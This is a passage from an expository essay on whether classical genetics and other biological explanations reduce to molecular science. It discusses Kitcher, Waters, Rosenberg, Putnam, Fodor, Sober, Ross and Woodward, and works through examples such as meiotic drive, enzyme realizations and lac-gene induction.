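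Rosenberg raised a similar objection in 1985. Many genes contribute to a fly's eye colour and each gene affects many traits, so he saw no manageable way to connect the genes of classical genetics with stretches of DNA. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Genetics* calls this the unconnectability objection. Waters answered in *Why the Anti-reductionist Consensus Won't Survive the Case of Classical Mendelian Genetics* (1990) that classical geneticists already knew about this complexity. Morgan's student Alfred Sturtevant wrote that no one gene makes a fly's eyes red, because at least five genes, and probably many more, must interact to produce the colour. A difference in one of them can still separate red-eyed flies from white-eyed ones. Classical geneticists explained differences between organisms by differences between genes, and molecular biologists routinely find those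 differences in the DNA. In 1990, for example, M. K. Bhattacharyya and colleagues traced the wrinkled seeds of Mendel's peas to a piece of DNA inserted into the gene for an enzyme that helps to make starch.

Philosophers still disagree about how well the concepts of classical and molecular genetics match. Baetu (2010) argues that classical and molecular geneticists pick out the same stretches of DNA more often than even Waters allowed. But *Has Classical Gene Position Been Practically Reduced?* points out that classical geneticists located a gene by a band on the chromosome, which does not correspond clearly to the numbered positions in a DNA sequence.

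Kitcher is right that nobody has a general structural definition of a gene, but deriving the rules of heredity may not require one. He considers a weaker link between genes and molecules, that every gene consists of DNA or RNA, and objects that a reductionist would then have to find a law for the distribution of all DNA and RNA. Such a law does exist for the DNA in paired chromosomes. Two stretches on different chromosomes assort independently whether or not either is a gene, and geneticists often trace stretches that are not genes through families. Kitcher himself reasons the same way about replication when he notes that, to show that genes can replicate, a chemist needs to show only that any stretch of DNA can, without deciding which stretches are genes. A reductionist who reasons this way about assortment still has to describe chromosomes, pairing and separation in molecular terms, which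 is the subject of Kitcher's remaining argument.

### Would the derivation explain anything?

Kitcher claims that even if someone derived independent assortment from chemistry, the derivation would not explain it. Genes on different chromosomes assort independently because meiosis is one of a class of processes he calls PS-processes, for "pairing and separation". In these processes, things come in pairs, the members of a pair may exchange matching parts, and then exactly one member of each pair goes into a new collection. If the choice within one pair does not affect the choice within another, the results are independent. Someone could run a PS-process with pairs of playing cards and a coin. Kitcher writes that it makes no difference whether genes consist "of nucleic acid or of swiss cheese".

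A molecular account would describe how particular molecules brought particular chromosomes together and pulled them apart. Kitcher argues that these processes have nothing in common at the molecular level, because many different bonds can hold a pair together and many forces, even gravity, can separate it. A molecular derivation would therefore miss the property that explains the result. Hilary Putnam had made a similar argument about why a square peg does not fit a round hole.

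Kitcher illustrates the point with birth records. In 1710 John Arbuthnot reported that more boys than girls had been born in London in each of the previous 82 years. If each sex had been equally likely to lead in any year, the odds against this would have been 2⁸² to one, or about 5 × 10²⁴ to one. Kitcher imagines a "Mad Mechanist" who explains the pattern by tracing every conception molecule by molecule and adding up the births. This would account for every birth but wouldn't show that the pattern was more than an accident. The statistician R. A. Fisher had a better explanation. Selection favours parents who produce the rarer sex, which keeps the numbers about equal at maturity. Since more boys than girls die young, more boys have to be born.

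According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Waters answers this "gory details" objection by arguing that Kitcher picked a poor example. The molecular machinery of meiosis is remarkably uniform from yeast to humans, and no organism separates its chromosomes by gravity. A footnote in Kitcher's 1984 paper strengthens this reply, because in it he accepts that imaginary processes without molecules do not settle the matter. A reductionist could identify meiosis with a narrower, purely molecular kind, if there were one.

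One exception to Waters's claim of uniformity comes from Morgan's own fruit flies. In most species, partner chromosomes swap segments, which helps hold them together until the spindle pulls them apart. In male fruit flies, the chromosomes don't swap segments. In 2005 Bruce McKee and colleagues identified two proteins that hold the partners together in males instead. Genes on different chromosomes still assort independently in both sexes, so an explanation that relied on segment swapping would fail for males. But the spindle pulls the partners apart in both sexes, so this variation is modest compared with the differences between Kitcher's electromagnetic, nuclear and gravitational forces.

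Waters thinks dominance, in which one allele masks another, is a better example of the variety Kitcher wanted. Geneticists treat all cases of complete dominance alike when they predict offspring, although several very different molecular mechanisms produce it. But if uniformity makes an explanation better, as Kitcher holds, then calling an allele dominant would explain more than describing how it masks the other, which Waters finds unacceptable. Sober (1999) regards much of Waters's criticism as in line with his own more general objections to arguments like Kitcher's. Kitcher can reply that the two explanations answer different questions. Someone asking why a quarter of the flies have purple eyes does not need to know why one red allele is enough to make eyes red, but someone asking about the pigment does.

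### Is the limit only in human minds?

Rosenberg objects that Kitcher's argument shows only what people can follow. He imagines a complete, very long list of the molecular processes that could carry out pairing and separation, "P₁ or P₂ or P₃ …". Everyone in the debate accepts that one of these processes brings about the result in each case of meiosis. If the list fails to explain independent assortment because it is too long to remember, Rosenberg argues, the failure comes from the limits of biologists' memory. He calls judging explanations by what people can follow "explanatory Protagoreanism", after the Greek philosopher Protagoras, who held that man is the measure of all things.

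In 1984, Kitcher had anticipated Rosenberg's charge that only our intellectual limits prevent the reduction. He replied that the molecular account fails objectively, because it does not show that any pair-separation process (PS-process) would produce the same distribution. A being with a perfect memory could read the entire list of molecular cases and still need to notice what they share. *Reduction and instrumentalism in genetics* (1992) also rejects Rosenberg's view, but argues that Kitcher misdiagnosed the main reason the reduction fails.

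According to Rosenberg, the processes are alike in that natural selection favoured each of them because it carries out pairing and separation. But this answer uses the concept of a PS-process, which the list was meant to replace. His being with a good memory can see what the listed processes have in common only by using Kitcher's concept, so Kitcher has the stronger argument on this point.

Kitcher's argument does not establish the autonomy of biology, however. The concept of a PS-process is no more biological than chemical, since it also applies to playing cards, and the independence follows from probability theory. Physicists leave out molecular detail too, as when they study turbulence. Kitcher has shown that a derivation which tracks every molecule leaves out what explains the rule, but not that a physicist would lack the terms to describe things that pair and separate.

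### When the rule fails

Molecular detail becomes more important when the classical rules give the wrong answer. Under Mendel's rule of equal segregation, an organism with two different alleles passes each to half its offspring. In meiotic drive, one allele goes to much more than half. Kitcher cites the t allele of the house mouse. Males with one t allele and one normal allele pass on the t allele about 95 per cent of the time.

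Suppose such a male also has alleles B and b on another chromosome. His offspring receive t with B and t with b about 47.5 per cent of the time each, and the normal allele with B or with b about 2.5 per cent each, instead of 25 per cent for each combination. The two genes are still independent, because B turns up half the time whichever allele comes with it, but t and the normal allele no longer have an equal chance of being passed on.

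The chromosomes of these mice separate normally, and the male makes equal numbers of both kinds of sperm. Genes in the t region, a long stretch of chromosome, disrupt the signals that control swimming in all his sperm. In 1999 Bernhard Herrmann and colleagues identified another gene in the region, which protects the sperm that carry it. The normal sperm, which lack it, swim badly and seldom reach the egg. Nobody could have learned this from the pairing and separation of chromosomes, because the bias arises after meiosis.

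In other cases the bias arises during meiosis. Only one of the four products of a female's meiosis becomes an egg, so a chromosome is more likely to be passed on if it faces the side of the cell that the egg will keep. In 2017 Takashi Akera, Michael Lampson and colleagues found that the spindle in mouse eggs has chemically different fibres on its two sides. Some chromosomes tend to detach from the fibres on the side that will be discarded and turn round. Kitcher was right that assortment depends on chromosomes having no preferred direction, but it takes molecular work to explain why they have one in some cases and not in others.

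Drive does not refute classical genetics, because breeders can detect it by counting offspring and allow for it by replacing one half with 95 per cent in their calculations. Molecular biologists explain why the figure is 95 per cent. Rosenberg (1997) goes further in *Reductionism Redux*, arguing that molecular biology shows classical genetics to be a useful teaching device but "fundamentally flawed". Baetu replies in *Mechanism schemas and the relationship between biological theories* that classical geneticists corrected Mendel's rules themselves when they discovered that neighbouring genes tend to be inherited together.

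Baetu also rejects the opposite view, that molecular detail never improves a classical explanation. Marfan, Loeys-Dietz and Ehlers-Danlos syndromes have similar symptoms, and doctors have often mistaken them for one inherited disease. But they are caused by mutations in different genes. Marfan syndrome involves a gene for a protein between cells, Loeys-Dietz a gene for a receptor on cells, and Ehlers-Danlos a gene for collagen. A geneticist who pooled the affected families and looked for a single gene would have the wrong hypothesis and make wrong predictions about the children.

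Baetu also discusses Huntington's disease, a fatal degeneration of the brain. Classical geneticists attributed it to a single dominant allele, but could not explain why about 5 per cent of the people who inherited the allele stayed well while the others fell ill to varying degrees. Molecular biologists found that the gene contains a repeated DNA sequence, CAG. Normal copies have fewer than 27 repeats and harmful ones have 36 or more, and more repeats generally cause more severe disease. The classical account's single harmful allele is therefore many different alleles. Some people with 36 to 39 repeats fall ill and others do not, so Baetu goes too far in thinking that this finding does away with the idea that an allele may or may not show its effects.

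He is more convincing when he denies that these corrections amount to a reduction, since geneticists put the new alleles into the same classical reasoning. A genetic counsellor still tells a parent with one harmful copy that each child has an even chance of inheriting it, and meiosis explains why. But the counsellor needs the number of repeats to say how likely the disease is and roughly when it may begin. That number can also grow between parent and child, especially when the father passes on the gene, which no one would expect from the pairing and separation of chromosomes alone.

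## Does it matter that one biological trait can have many physical forms?

Kitcher's claim that independent assortment would hold even for genes made of Swiss cheese is one case of a wider argument that Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor developed in the 1960s and 1970s, mainly to show that psychology does not reduce to the science of the brain. An octopus and a human can presumably both feel pain, although their nervous systems differ greatly, so pain cannot be identical to one kind of human brain state. Philosophers of biology borrowed the argument because eyes, hearts and genes also seem to vary in their physical makeup. This multiple realizability is a problem for type physicalism. It is less clear that it also rules out explanatory reduction, though Putnam and Fodor both thought it did, for different reasons.

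### Putnam's peg

Putnam, who had co-written the 1958 case for the unity of science, illustrated his change of mind in 1975 with a wooden board. It has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch on each side. A rigid cubical peg 15/16 of an inch wide goes through the square hole but not the round one, because each face of the peg measures 15/16 × √2, or about 1.33 inches, from corner to corner. In principle, someone could instead describe every atom in the peg and the board and calculate that the peg won't fit through the round hole. Putnam thought this would be either no explanation or a "terrible" one, because it hides the shapes and the rigidity under detail that makes no difference. The geometrical explanation also covers pegs of oak, steel and ice, and Putnam held that greater generality makes an explanation objectively better.

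Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, replies that an explanation can include more detail than people want and still explain. It would be a mistake to say that the peg goes through only one hole because it is green, since its colour has no influence on whether it fits. The arrangement of its atoms does have an influence, because it makes the peg rigid and cubical.

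A defender of Putnam might answer that the peg's atoms and its colour fail the same test. The peg would still have fitted only the square hole if it had been blue, or if it had been made of different atoms but kept its size, shape and rigidity. But to test fairly, we must also ask whether the peg would have behaved differently if its shape had changed while every atom stayed where it was. That change is impossible, so the question has no useful answer, and the test cannot show that the shape is a cause and the atoms are not. Sober adds that the test gives wrong results elsewhere. If Holmes and Watson shoot Moriarty through the heart at the same moment, he would still have died if either one had not fired, so the test implies that neither man killed him.

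Sober thinks generality and depth are competing virtues of an explanation. The geometrical explanation covers an oak peg and a steel peg at once, while the atomic one shows how the two different materials produce the same result. He thinks no objective rule ranks generality against depth, so the choice is a matter of taste. Scientists have good reason to prefer unified theories when deciding what to believe, because such theories tend to predict better than disunified ones that fit the data about equally well. But in Putnam's example both explanations are true, and the only question is which one to give.

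### Fodor's argument about laws

Fodor's concern was with laws. His 1974 paper had the subtitle "The Disunity of Science as a Working Hypothesis", a reversal of Oppenheim and Putnam's title. Suppose a higher-level science has a law that whatever has property P goes on to have property Q. P can take any of the physical forms A₁ to Aₙ, and Q any of the forms B₁ to Bₙ. For example, P could be smoking, the A's the different carcinogens in smoke, Q lung cancer and the B's different kinds of tumour, if smoking always caused cancer. A reductionist can then derive the law as follows:

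1. Aᵢ → Bᵢ, for each i from 1 to n (the lower-level laws)
2. (A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ) → (B₁ or B₂ or … or Bₙ) (from line 1)
3. P ↔ (A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ) (a bridge principle)
4. Q ↔ (B₁ or B₂ or … or Bₙ) (a bridge principle)
5. Therefore P → Q

Fodor accepted the logic and token physicalism, but he objected that the derivation does not explain why line 5 is a law. He thought that such an explanation requires every premise to be a law, and that laws connect natural kinds, which are real divisions in nature. A long list of physically unrelated things joined by "or" is not a natural kind, so although each statement in line 1 is a law, lines 2, 3 and 4 are only true statements about lists.

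Sober finds it hard to believe that the word "or" could make the derivation useless. Someone who follows it learns why P always leads to Q, and if the premises are necessary, as Fodor grants, then so is the conclusion. Some ordinary laws also look disjunctive. The law that water at a certain pressure boils above 100°C implies that it boils at 101°C, at 102°C, and so on. Fodor could answer that water boils by the same process at all these temperatures, whereas the different forms of a biological property work in different ways. Sober accepts the contrast but does not see why it would prevent a disjunction from being a law. Fodor admitted that his ban on disjunctive laws was "not strictly mandatory". He defended it on the ground that without it he would have no account of what a natural kind is, but that does not show that the ban is correct.

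Physics provides a precedent for reducing a property that has many forms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, temperature is not the same thing in a solid as in a gas, and even a vacuum without molecules can have a temperature. Yet thermodynamics is the textbook case of a successful reduction, and physicists carried it out separately for each state of matter. The philosophers David Lewis and Jaegwon Kim proposed doing the same in psychology, with one reduction for human pain and another for mollusc pain. Sober thinks such local reductions answer only a narrower question. If biologists explain something in terms of eyes in general, separate physical accounts of the human eye and the fly's eye do not replace that explanation.

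Some antireductionists now make a different complaint, that physics cannot describe the patterns that biologists study. The word "eye" expresses something that eyes have in common, but a list of their physical structures does not. Sober compares such a list to saying that what pineapples and prime numbers have in common is that each is either a pineapple or a prime number. He does not decide whether the complaint is right, but he points out that describing a fact is different from explaining it, and that Putnam and Fodor were arguing about explanation. A physicist could borrow the word "eye" from biology to state what needs explaining, then explain it with optics and chemistry.

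Ernest Nagel's bridge principles allow such borrowing, but how far it helps the reductionist depends on how the physicist uses the borrowed word. If the word only identifies the thing to be explained, physics can still supply the whole explanation. But a physicist who borrowed Kitcher's idea of pairing and separation would be borrowing part of the explanation.

### How common is multiple realization?

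The argument assumes that biological kinds have many physical forms, which the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro questioned in 2000. He pointed out that two corkscrews that differ only in colour are not different realizations of a corkscrew, because colour has nothing to do with removing corks. The same is true of a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one, if both are rigid enough. But a waiter's corkscrew and a winged corkscrew are different realizations, because they pull the cork by different mechanical principles.

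Shapiro then posed a dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. If two organs share the properties that matter to their function, they are not different realizations of it. If they share few of these properties, few laws will cover both, and those will be "numbingly dull", such as the law that camera eyes and compound eyes both allow animals to see. Mark Couch made a related point about octopus and primate eyes. They differ in their pigments, retinas and way of focusing, but they also respond to different light and at different speeds, so their functions are similar but not identical.

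Rosenberg (2001), in *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences*, argues that evolution makes multiple realization almost inevitable. Natural selection favours variants for their effects, so it cannot favour one structure over another that has the same effect. Competing organisms also keep changing the conditions each has to meet, and given enough time some lineage will evolve a new way to perform an old function. Biologists once thought that all genes were made of DNA, then found viruses with genes made of RNA. Rosenberg also cites prions, the misfolded proteins that cause mad cow disease and pass their shape on to other proteins. The prion example is weaker, because a prion can only convert proteins that the host makes from its own genes.

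If Rosenberg is right, the lists in Fodor's bridge principles will keep growing as long as life evolves. But this does not save Fodor's position, because the same process that multiplies the physical forms of a biological kind also produces exceptions to generalisations about it, so line 5 of the derivation may not be a law either. Rosenberg concludes that anyone who defends the autonomy of biology on these grounds must say how biologists explain things without laws.

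In a 2016 book, Thomas Polger and Shapiro turned the corkscrew example into a test, with four conditions, for whether two things are different physical forms of the same kind. A higher-level science must put them in the same kind, and a lower-level science must put them in different kinds. The differences between them must contribute to how each performs the shared function, and must go beyond the variation in performance that the higher-level science allows for. Polger and Shapiro concluded that cases that pass are "relatively rare in nature".

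Fang (2018), in *The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology*, applies the same test and concludes that such cases are not hard to find. One disputed case is an experiment in which researchers rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of ferrets to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. The animals could see with it, though less sharply than normal ferrets. Polger and Shapiro deny that this is multiple realization. The rewired region had developed columns of cells tuned to the orientation of lines, as the normal visual region does, and where its structure fell short of the normal one, the animals' sight was worse. Fang replies that a short-sighted ferret also sees badly and nobody classes its vision as a different kind. This is a fair defence of the claim that the function is the same, but the rewired region worked partly by coming to resemble the normal one, so it is a poor example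 of doing the same job in a different way.

Fang's second case is a pair of unrelated enzymes, pyruvate formate lyase and biosynthetic thiolase, which use quite different chemistry. Fang treats their reactions as identical on the grounds that they share a classification number, but their standard numbers are 2.3.1.54 and 2.3.1.9. The enzymes also act on different starting molecules, so Couch's objection about similar functions applies. Aldolase, which cells use to break down sugar, is a better example. Animal aldolase briefly bonds the sugar to one of its amino acids, while the aldolase of fungi and many bacteria uses a metal ion, usually zinc. Both split the same molecule into the same two pieces, and biochemists give them the same classification number.

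Antarctic icefish show the same thing in whole animals. They have no haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in other fish's blood, so oxygen travels dissolved in their blood. Each millilitre holds at most a tenth as much oxygen as the blood of closely related red-blooded species. To deliver oxygen at the same rate, an icefish heart would have to pump at least ten times as much blood. Icefish come close by pumping 6 to 15 times as much per beat as other bony fish, though at a low heart rate, and they also need less oxygen. Crabs and octopuses carry oxygen with haemocyanin, which binds it with copper where haemoglobin uses iron.

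Fang (2020), in *Multiple Realization in Systems Biology*, finds further cases in the circuits that control genes. A cell that makes a protein at a constant rate, and removes or dilutes it at rate α, takes ln 2/α to reach half the final level. Cells often need to respond faster, and one way is to start at a high rate and then cut back. In one circuit, the protein represses its own gene as it accumulates. In another, the regulator that switches the gene on also switches on a second regulator, which later represses the gene. If the second regulator cuts production by a factor F, and does so after the halfway point, the time to reach half the final level is

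T = (1/α) ln[2F / (2F − 1)]

For F = 10 this is about 0.05/α, compared with 0.69/α at a constant rate, so the cell responds about 13 times faster. The two circuits are wired differently but do the same job, which is to reach a certain concentration quickly. A physicist can define and measure that. Like temperature, this property can take many physical forms and still be described by physics.

Research on memory provides evidence on the other side. Flies, sea slugs and mice have very different brains, but all of them use the same chain of molecular signals to turn short-term memories into long-term ones. The philosopher John Bickle takes this as a sign that the apparent variety disappears at the molecular level. Ken Aizawa replies that the proteins in the chain and the DNA that codes for them differ between species. Both descriptions are accurate, and the choice between them depends on how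 finely someone sorts molecules into kinds. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale have argued that philosophers often find multiple realization only because they sort functions coarsely and brains finely.

Nobody has counted cases of multiple realization in a representative sample of biological traits, so there is little statistical support for calling it either rare or widespread. The examples, from single enzymes to the circulation of a fish, do establish that it happens. In *Autonomy and multiple realization* (2008), Robert Richardson argued that biological cases support "a degree of autonomy" for higher-level explanation, without the dire consequences for reduction that critics of the idea had feared.

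### Which cause should an explanation cite?

Few causes in biology produce their effects every time, so most of its generalisations are about probabilities. Sober uses smoking to show what multiple realizability does to these. Suppose that cigarettes contain one of two carcinogens, A₁ or A₂, and let P be smoking and Q lung cancer. Then

Pr(Q | P) = Pr(Q | A₁) × Pr(A₁ | P) + Pr(Q | A₂) × Pr(A₂ | P)

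The risk from smoking is therefore an average of the two risks, weighted by how common each carcinogen is. Sober gives no figures, but some invented ones make the consequence clear. Let A₁ cause cancer with probability 0.3 and A₂ with probability 0.1. If A₁ is in 60 per cent of cigarettes and A₂ in the other 40 per cent, the risk from smoking is

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.22

If manufacturers change their tobacco so that the shares become 20 and 80 per cent, the risk is

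0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.14

The figure for smoking has fallen by more than a third, though both carcinogens are as dangerous as before. Sober remarks in a note that if a law must hold at all times, a probability of this sort likely does not count as a law.

Changing the mix of tobacco changes the exact average risk for smokers, but the average always lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The claim that smoking causes cancer therefore remains true whatever the mix, as long as non-smokers have a risk below 0.1. The lower-level figures may also depend on a mix, since 0.3 could itself be an average over people with different genes. Sober's related argument that only physics could be causally complete, with nothing left for higher-level facts to add, starts from this dependence on the mix.

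Sober also uses the example against Putnam. For a patient who inhaled A₁, the explanation that cites A₁ gives a probability of 0.3, while the one that cites smoking gives 0.22. The two carcinogens may also tend to cause different tumours, which respond to different treatments, so a doctor would have no reason to call it irrelevant which one the patient inhaled.

Ross (2020), in *Multiple Realizability from a Causal Perspective*, objects that this concerns one patient, whereas Putnam and Fodor cared about types. She argues that even the peg was an example of a type. Putnam wrote that people want to generalise to other rigid objects because there will never be another peg with exactly the same molecular structure. Ross therefore thinks we should ask why people in a population get lung cancer, and that "smoking" is objectively the better answer to that question.

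On Ross's interventionist account, C causes E if changing C, while leaving the background conditions alone, would change E. Causes can differ in scope, meaning how many of the cases of E they control. Assume that only smokers get lung cancer. If everyone stopped smoking, all the cases would disappear. If manufacturers removed A₁ and put nothing in its place, only the cases it causes would disappear, which are 0.18 out of 0.22 (82 per cent) under the first mix and 0.06 out of 0.14 (43 per cent) under the second. She is right that one carcinogen controls fewer cases than smoking does, but how many fewer again depends on the mix.

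Scope is related to proportionality, the requirement that a cited cause contain neither too much nor too little detail for its effect. The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a scarlet card, saying that scarlet made it peck is misleading, because it would have pecked at crimson too. If the pigeon had been trained to peck only at scarlet, "red" would be the misleading answer. Ross argues that naming A₁ as the cause of lung cancer similarly suggests that people who avoid A₁ are safe. The lower-level explanation fails because it covers too few cases, not, as Sober claims, because it contains more than some people want to hear.

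A reductionist could list all the carcinogens, but Ross objects that scientists rarely explain anything that way, that it is unclear what intervening on "A₁ or A₂ or A₃" would mean, and that a list doesn't explain why such different causes have the same effect. The last objection is the strongest, because it would hold even for someone with the patience to go through the whole list. The first is weaker, because Sober asked what an ideal physics could explain, and current scientific practice doesn't settle that.

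Ross and Sober disagree less than her criticism of him suggests. She reads him as saying that lower-level explanations are objectively superior, but he calls it a mistake to think that they are always better. She in turn accepts that the right level depends on which effect someone wants to explain. She goes beyond Sober by showing that once someone has chosen the effect, which cause fits it best is no longer a matter of taste.

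The best-fitting cause need not be at a high level. Retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease that gradually destroys sight, can result from any of between 75 and 300 different mutations. Unlike the carcinogens in the smoking example, these mutations are not different forms of one higher-level cause, but they all lead to the death of the light-sensitive cells in the retina. Ross thinks Parkinson's disease has a similar structure, with different causes converging on the death of the brain cells that produce dopamine. In other diseases the causes may converge on a single molecule or on a network of brain regions. She concludes that biologists have to find the level at which the causes converge, and that multiple realizability therefore gives no general support to either reductionism or strict autonomy.

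Treatment for inherited blindness draws on both levels, the gene and the cell. In 2017 US regulators approved a gene therapy that supplies a working copy of one gene, RPE65. It helps only patients whose disease comes from mutations in that gene. For other patients, doctors need either to identify the mutation responsible or to use a treatment aimed at the dying cells, such as a retinal implant, which does not depend on the mutation.

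## When can physical detail be left out without losing part of the explanation?

Whether a doctor can ignore the mutation behind a patient's blindness depends on the treatment. The philosopher James Woodward has tried to say, for science in general, when an explanation can leave out lower-level detail without losing anything. He starts from interventionism, the account of causation that Ross relied on.

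### Interventions and three tests

On the interventionist account, X causes Y if, in at least some background conditions, an intervention on X would change Y. An intervention is an idealised experiment that alters X and can affect Y only through X. A falling barometer usually comes before a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't produce one, so the reading is not a cause of the storm. Medical researchers come close to an intervention when they toss a coin to decide which patients get a drug, because the toss is unrelated to anything else that might help a patient recover. An intervention need not be practical. The Moon counts as a cause of the tides because moving it would change them, though nobody can move it.

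The variables X and Y can be anything with at least two possible values. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, gives the example of tickling. Tickling causes laughter because changing whether someone is tickled changes whether they laugh, as long as they are neither furious nor in a coma. We can establish this without describing the tickling in molecular terms. The causes biologists cite therefore count as genuine causes, but so do the molecular causes of the same laugh, and the definition does not determine which belong in the explanation.

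Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, compares true causal claims by three further tests: proportionality, stability and conditional irrelevance. A proportional claim includes neither too much detail nor too little. A causal relationship is stable if it still holds when background conditions change. Lower-level detail is conditionally irrelevant to an effect if changing the detail does not change the effect when the higher-level facts are held fixed.

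### Two ways to switch on a gene

The gut bacterium *E. coli* needs special proteins to live on lactose, the sugar in milk. One carries lactose into the cell, and another, the enzyme β-galactosidase, splits it into simpler sugars. When lactose is absent, a repressor protein binds to the DNA beside the genes for these proteins (the lac genes) and blocks their transcription, the copying of genes into messenger RNA. When lactose arrives, the few β-galactosidase molecules already in the cell turn some of it into a slightly different sugar, allolactose, which binds to the repressor and makes it detach from the DNA.

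Molecular biologists often operate this switch with an artificial molecule called IPTG. It resembles allolactose closely enough to take the repressor off the DNA, but it has a sulphur atom in place of the oxygen at the bond that β-galactosidase splits, so the enzyme cannot break it down and the cell gets no food from it.

Suppose an experimenter puts bacteria into four dishes of water and mineral salts, then adds nothing to the first, glycerol to the second, lactose to the third and IPTG to the fourth. Glycerol is a food that does not affect the repressor. The experimenter measures transcription over the first few minutes and growth over the next day.

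| Added to the dish | Repressor | Transcription of the lac genes | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | on the DNA | low | no |
| Glycerol | on the DNA | low | yes |
| Lactose | off the DNA | high | yes |
| IPTG | off the DNA | high | no |

The table simplifies a little, since starving cells soon cut back on making proteins of any kind. Let D be the detailed variable, here the substance in the dish, and let C be the coarser one, here whether the repressor is on the DNA. The value of D fixes the value of C. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(D = d) means intervening to give D the value d. D is conditionally irrelevant to an effect E, given C, if

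P(E | do(D = d₁)) = P(E | do(D = d₂))

for any two values d₁ and d₂ that give C the same value. If E is transcription, the condition holds. Lactose and IPTG both take the repressor off, and the probability of high transcription is the same for both. The substance is not irrelevant outright, because swapping plain water for IPTG does change transcription, but it does so only by moving the repressor. If E is growth, the condition fails. Lactose and IPTG leave the repressor in the same place, and the bacteria grow on one and not on the other.

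Explanatory autonomy therefore depends on which effect is being explained. Someone explaining transcription can stop at the repressor's removal from the DNA, but someone explaining growth has to know which molecule removed it. The time period also matters. The cell uses up lactose, after which the repressor returns to the DNA, whereas IPTG stays and keeps the genes on, so the choice of molecule affects transcription the next day. It can also affect growth in a dish that contains other food. In 2005 Erez Dekel and Uri Alon found that bacteria living on glycerol grew about 4.5 per cent more slowly when IPTG made them produce lac proteins they could not use.

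The lac genes also show that stability comes in degrees. The link between the repressor and transcription depends on how much glucose the cell has. When glucose is plentiful, a second protein that helps start transcription stays off the DNA, so the cell transcribes the lac genes at a lower rate even with the repressor gone. The link between a triplet of DNA letters and the amino acid it codes for is far more stable, since it holds with few exceptions from bacteria to humans.

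A reductionist can accept all of this. "The repressor is on the DNA" describes one large molecule touching another, and chemists can explain why the choice of inducer doesn't matter to transcription. Both inducers fit the same pocket in the repressor and hold it in a shape that binds DNA weakly. The example shows that an explanation can omit some physical detail, but the description that remains is still physical.

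### Do the tests pick out the right level?

Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, report that most philosophers of explanation now accept that the best explanations need not be the most fundamental. Franklin-Hall objects that interventionism cannot show why. In 2003 Woodward judged explanations by how many questions they answer about what would have happened if things had been different. A detailed molecular explanation includes more of the factors on which the effect depends, so it answers more of these questions and always ranks above the higher-level one.

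Proportionality was supposed to correct this, but Franklin-Hall argues that it cannot choose between levels. Suppose a car takes a bend at 50 miles per hour and crashes, and that it would have crashed at any speed above 30. One explanation uses a variable with the values "over 30" and "not over 30". Another uses a variable with the values "exactly 50" and "exactly 20". In both, changing the value changes whether the car crashes, so both explanations are proportional. The second is proportional because its variable leaves out all the other speeds.

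The obvious fix is to require the values to cover every possibility. This rules out the variable with only two exact speeds, but Franklin-Hall argues that it leads to explanations so general that they are almost empty. Yablo's pigeon would also peck if someone offered it food, tickled its chin or stimulated part of its brain with an electrode. A variable that covers every possibility, and draws no distinctions that don't affect whether the pigeon pecks, has one value for "red target, or food, or tickling, or an electrode" and another for everything else. At the limit, the explanation is that something happened that was enough to make the pigeon peck. Franklin-Hall considers balancing this requirement against stability and finds that the results still don't match the explanations scientists give. She thinks the underlying problem is that interventionists allow almost anything to be a variable,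 though she adds that every causal theory of explanation faces some version of the problem.

One reply is to prefer variables that mark natural divisions. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* credits Yablo with a version of this, in which naturalness and proportionality trade off. "Red" is a better candidate for a natural division than the list of things that make a pigeon peck. But a defender of biology's autonomy cannot take naturalness for granted, because the dispute between Thomas Nagel and Denis Noble was about whether "wing" and "gene" mark real divisions in nature.

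In his later reply, *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, Woodward no longer requires a proportional cause to leave out every distinction that makes no difference. Proportionality now permits coarse variables but doesn't require them. An explanation in terms of fundamental physics would then satisfy the test best, but Woodward points out that nobody ever has one to offer, because nobody knows the exact physical state of a pigeon or the final laws of physics. This gives biologists a good reason to work as they do, but the reason depends on human ignorance, so it supports only what Nagel called epistemological antireductionism.

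### Proportionality or control?

Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, turn the tests into numbers. They begin with mutual information, I(X;Y), which is how much learning the value of X reduces uncertainty about Y on average, when the values of X come from interventions. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Writing H for the uncertainty (entropy) of a variable or a pair of variables, they measure

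proportionality = I(X;Y) / H(X,Y)

specificity = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

Specificity is the share of the uncertainty about an effect that its cause removes, so it indicates how much control the cause gives. DNA is the standard example of a highly specific cause. Different changes to its sequence affect an organism's development in correspondingly different ways, whereas interfering with the machinery that reads DNA has broad effects.

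If the treatments in the four dishes are equally common, the substance has 2 bits of uncertainty, and the repressor's position and transcription have 1 bit each. Either the substance or the repressor's position is enough to tell whether transcription is high, so each provides 1 bit of information about transcription and has a specificity of 1. Proportionality is 1/2 for the substance and 1 for the repressor's position. For growth, the substance still has a specificity of 1, but the repressor's position has a specificity of 0, because half the dishes with the repressor on show growth, as do half of those with it off.

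Gebharter and Eronen conclude that proportionality is irrelevant to whether higher-level causes can be autonomous, and that specificity is much more informative. Suppose we changed the example of the dishes so that lactose always switched the genes on but IPTG did so only nine times in ten. A biologist who recorded only whether an inducer was present would lose some information about transcription, and specificity would fall from 0.88 to 0.86. Yet proportionality would rise from 0.42 to 0.75, because the coarser variable makes fewer distinctions. A description can therefore score high on proportionality and still leave out something relevant to the effect.

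Specificity cannot make the coarse description better than the detailed one either. Because D fixes C,

I(D;E) = I(C;E) + I(D;E | C)

The last term is the information that the detail adds once C is known. It cannot be negative, and it is zero when the detail is conditionally irrelevant. So on this measure, a higher-level cause can do as well as a lower-level one but never better.

### Autonomy by degrees

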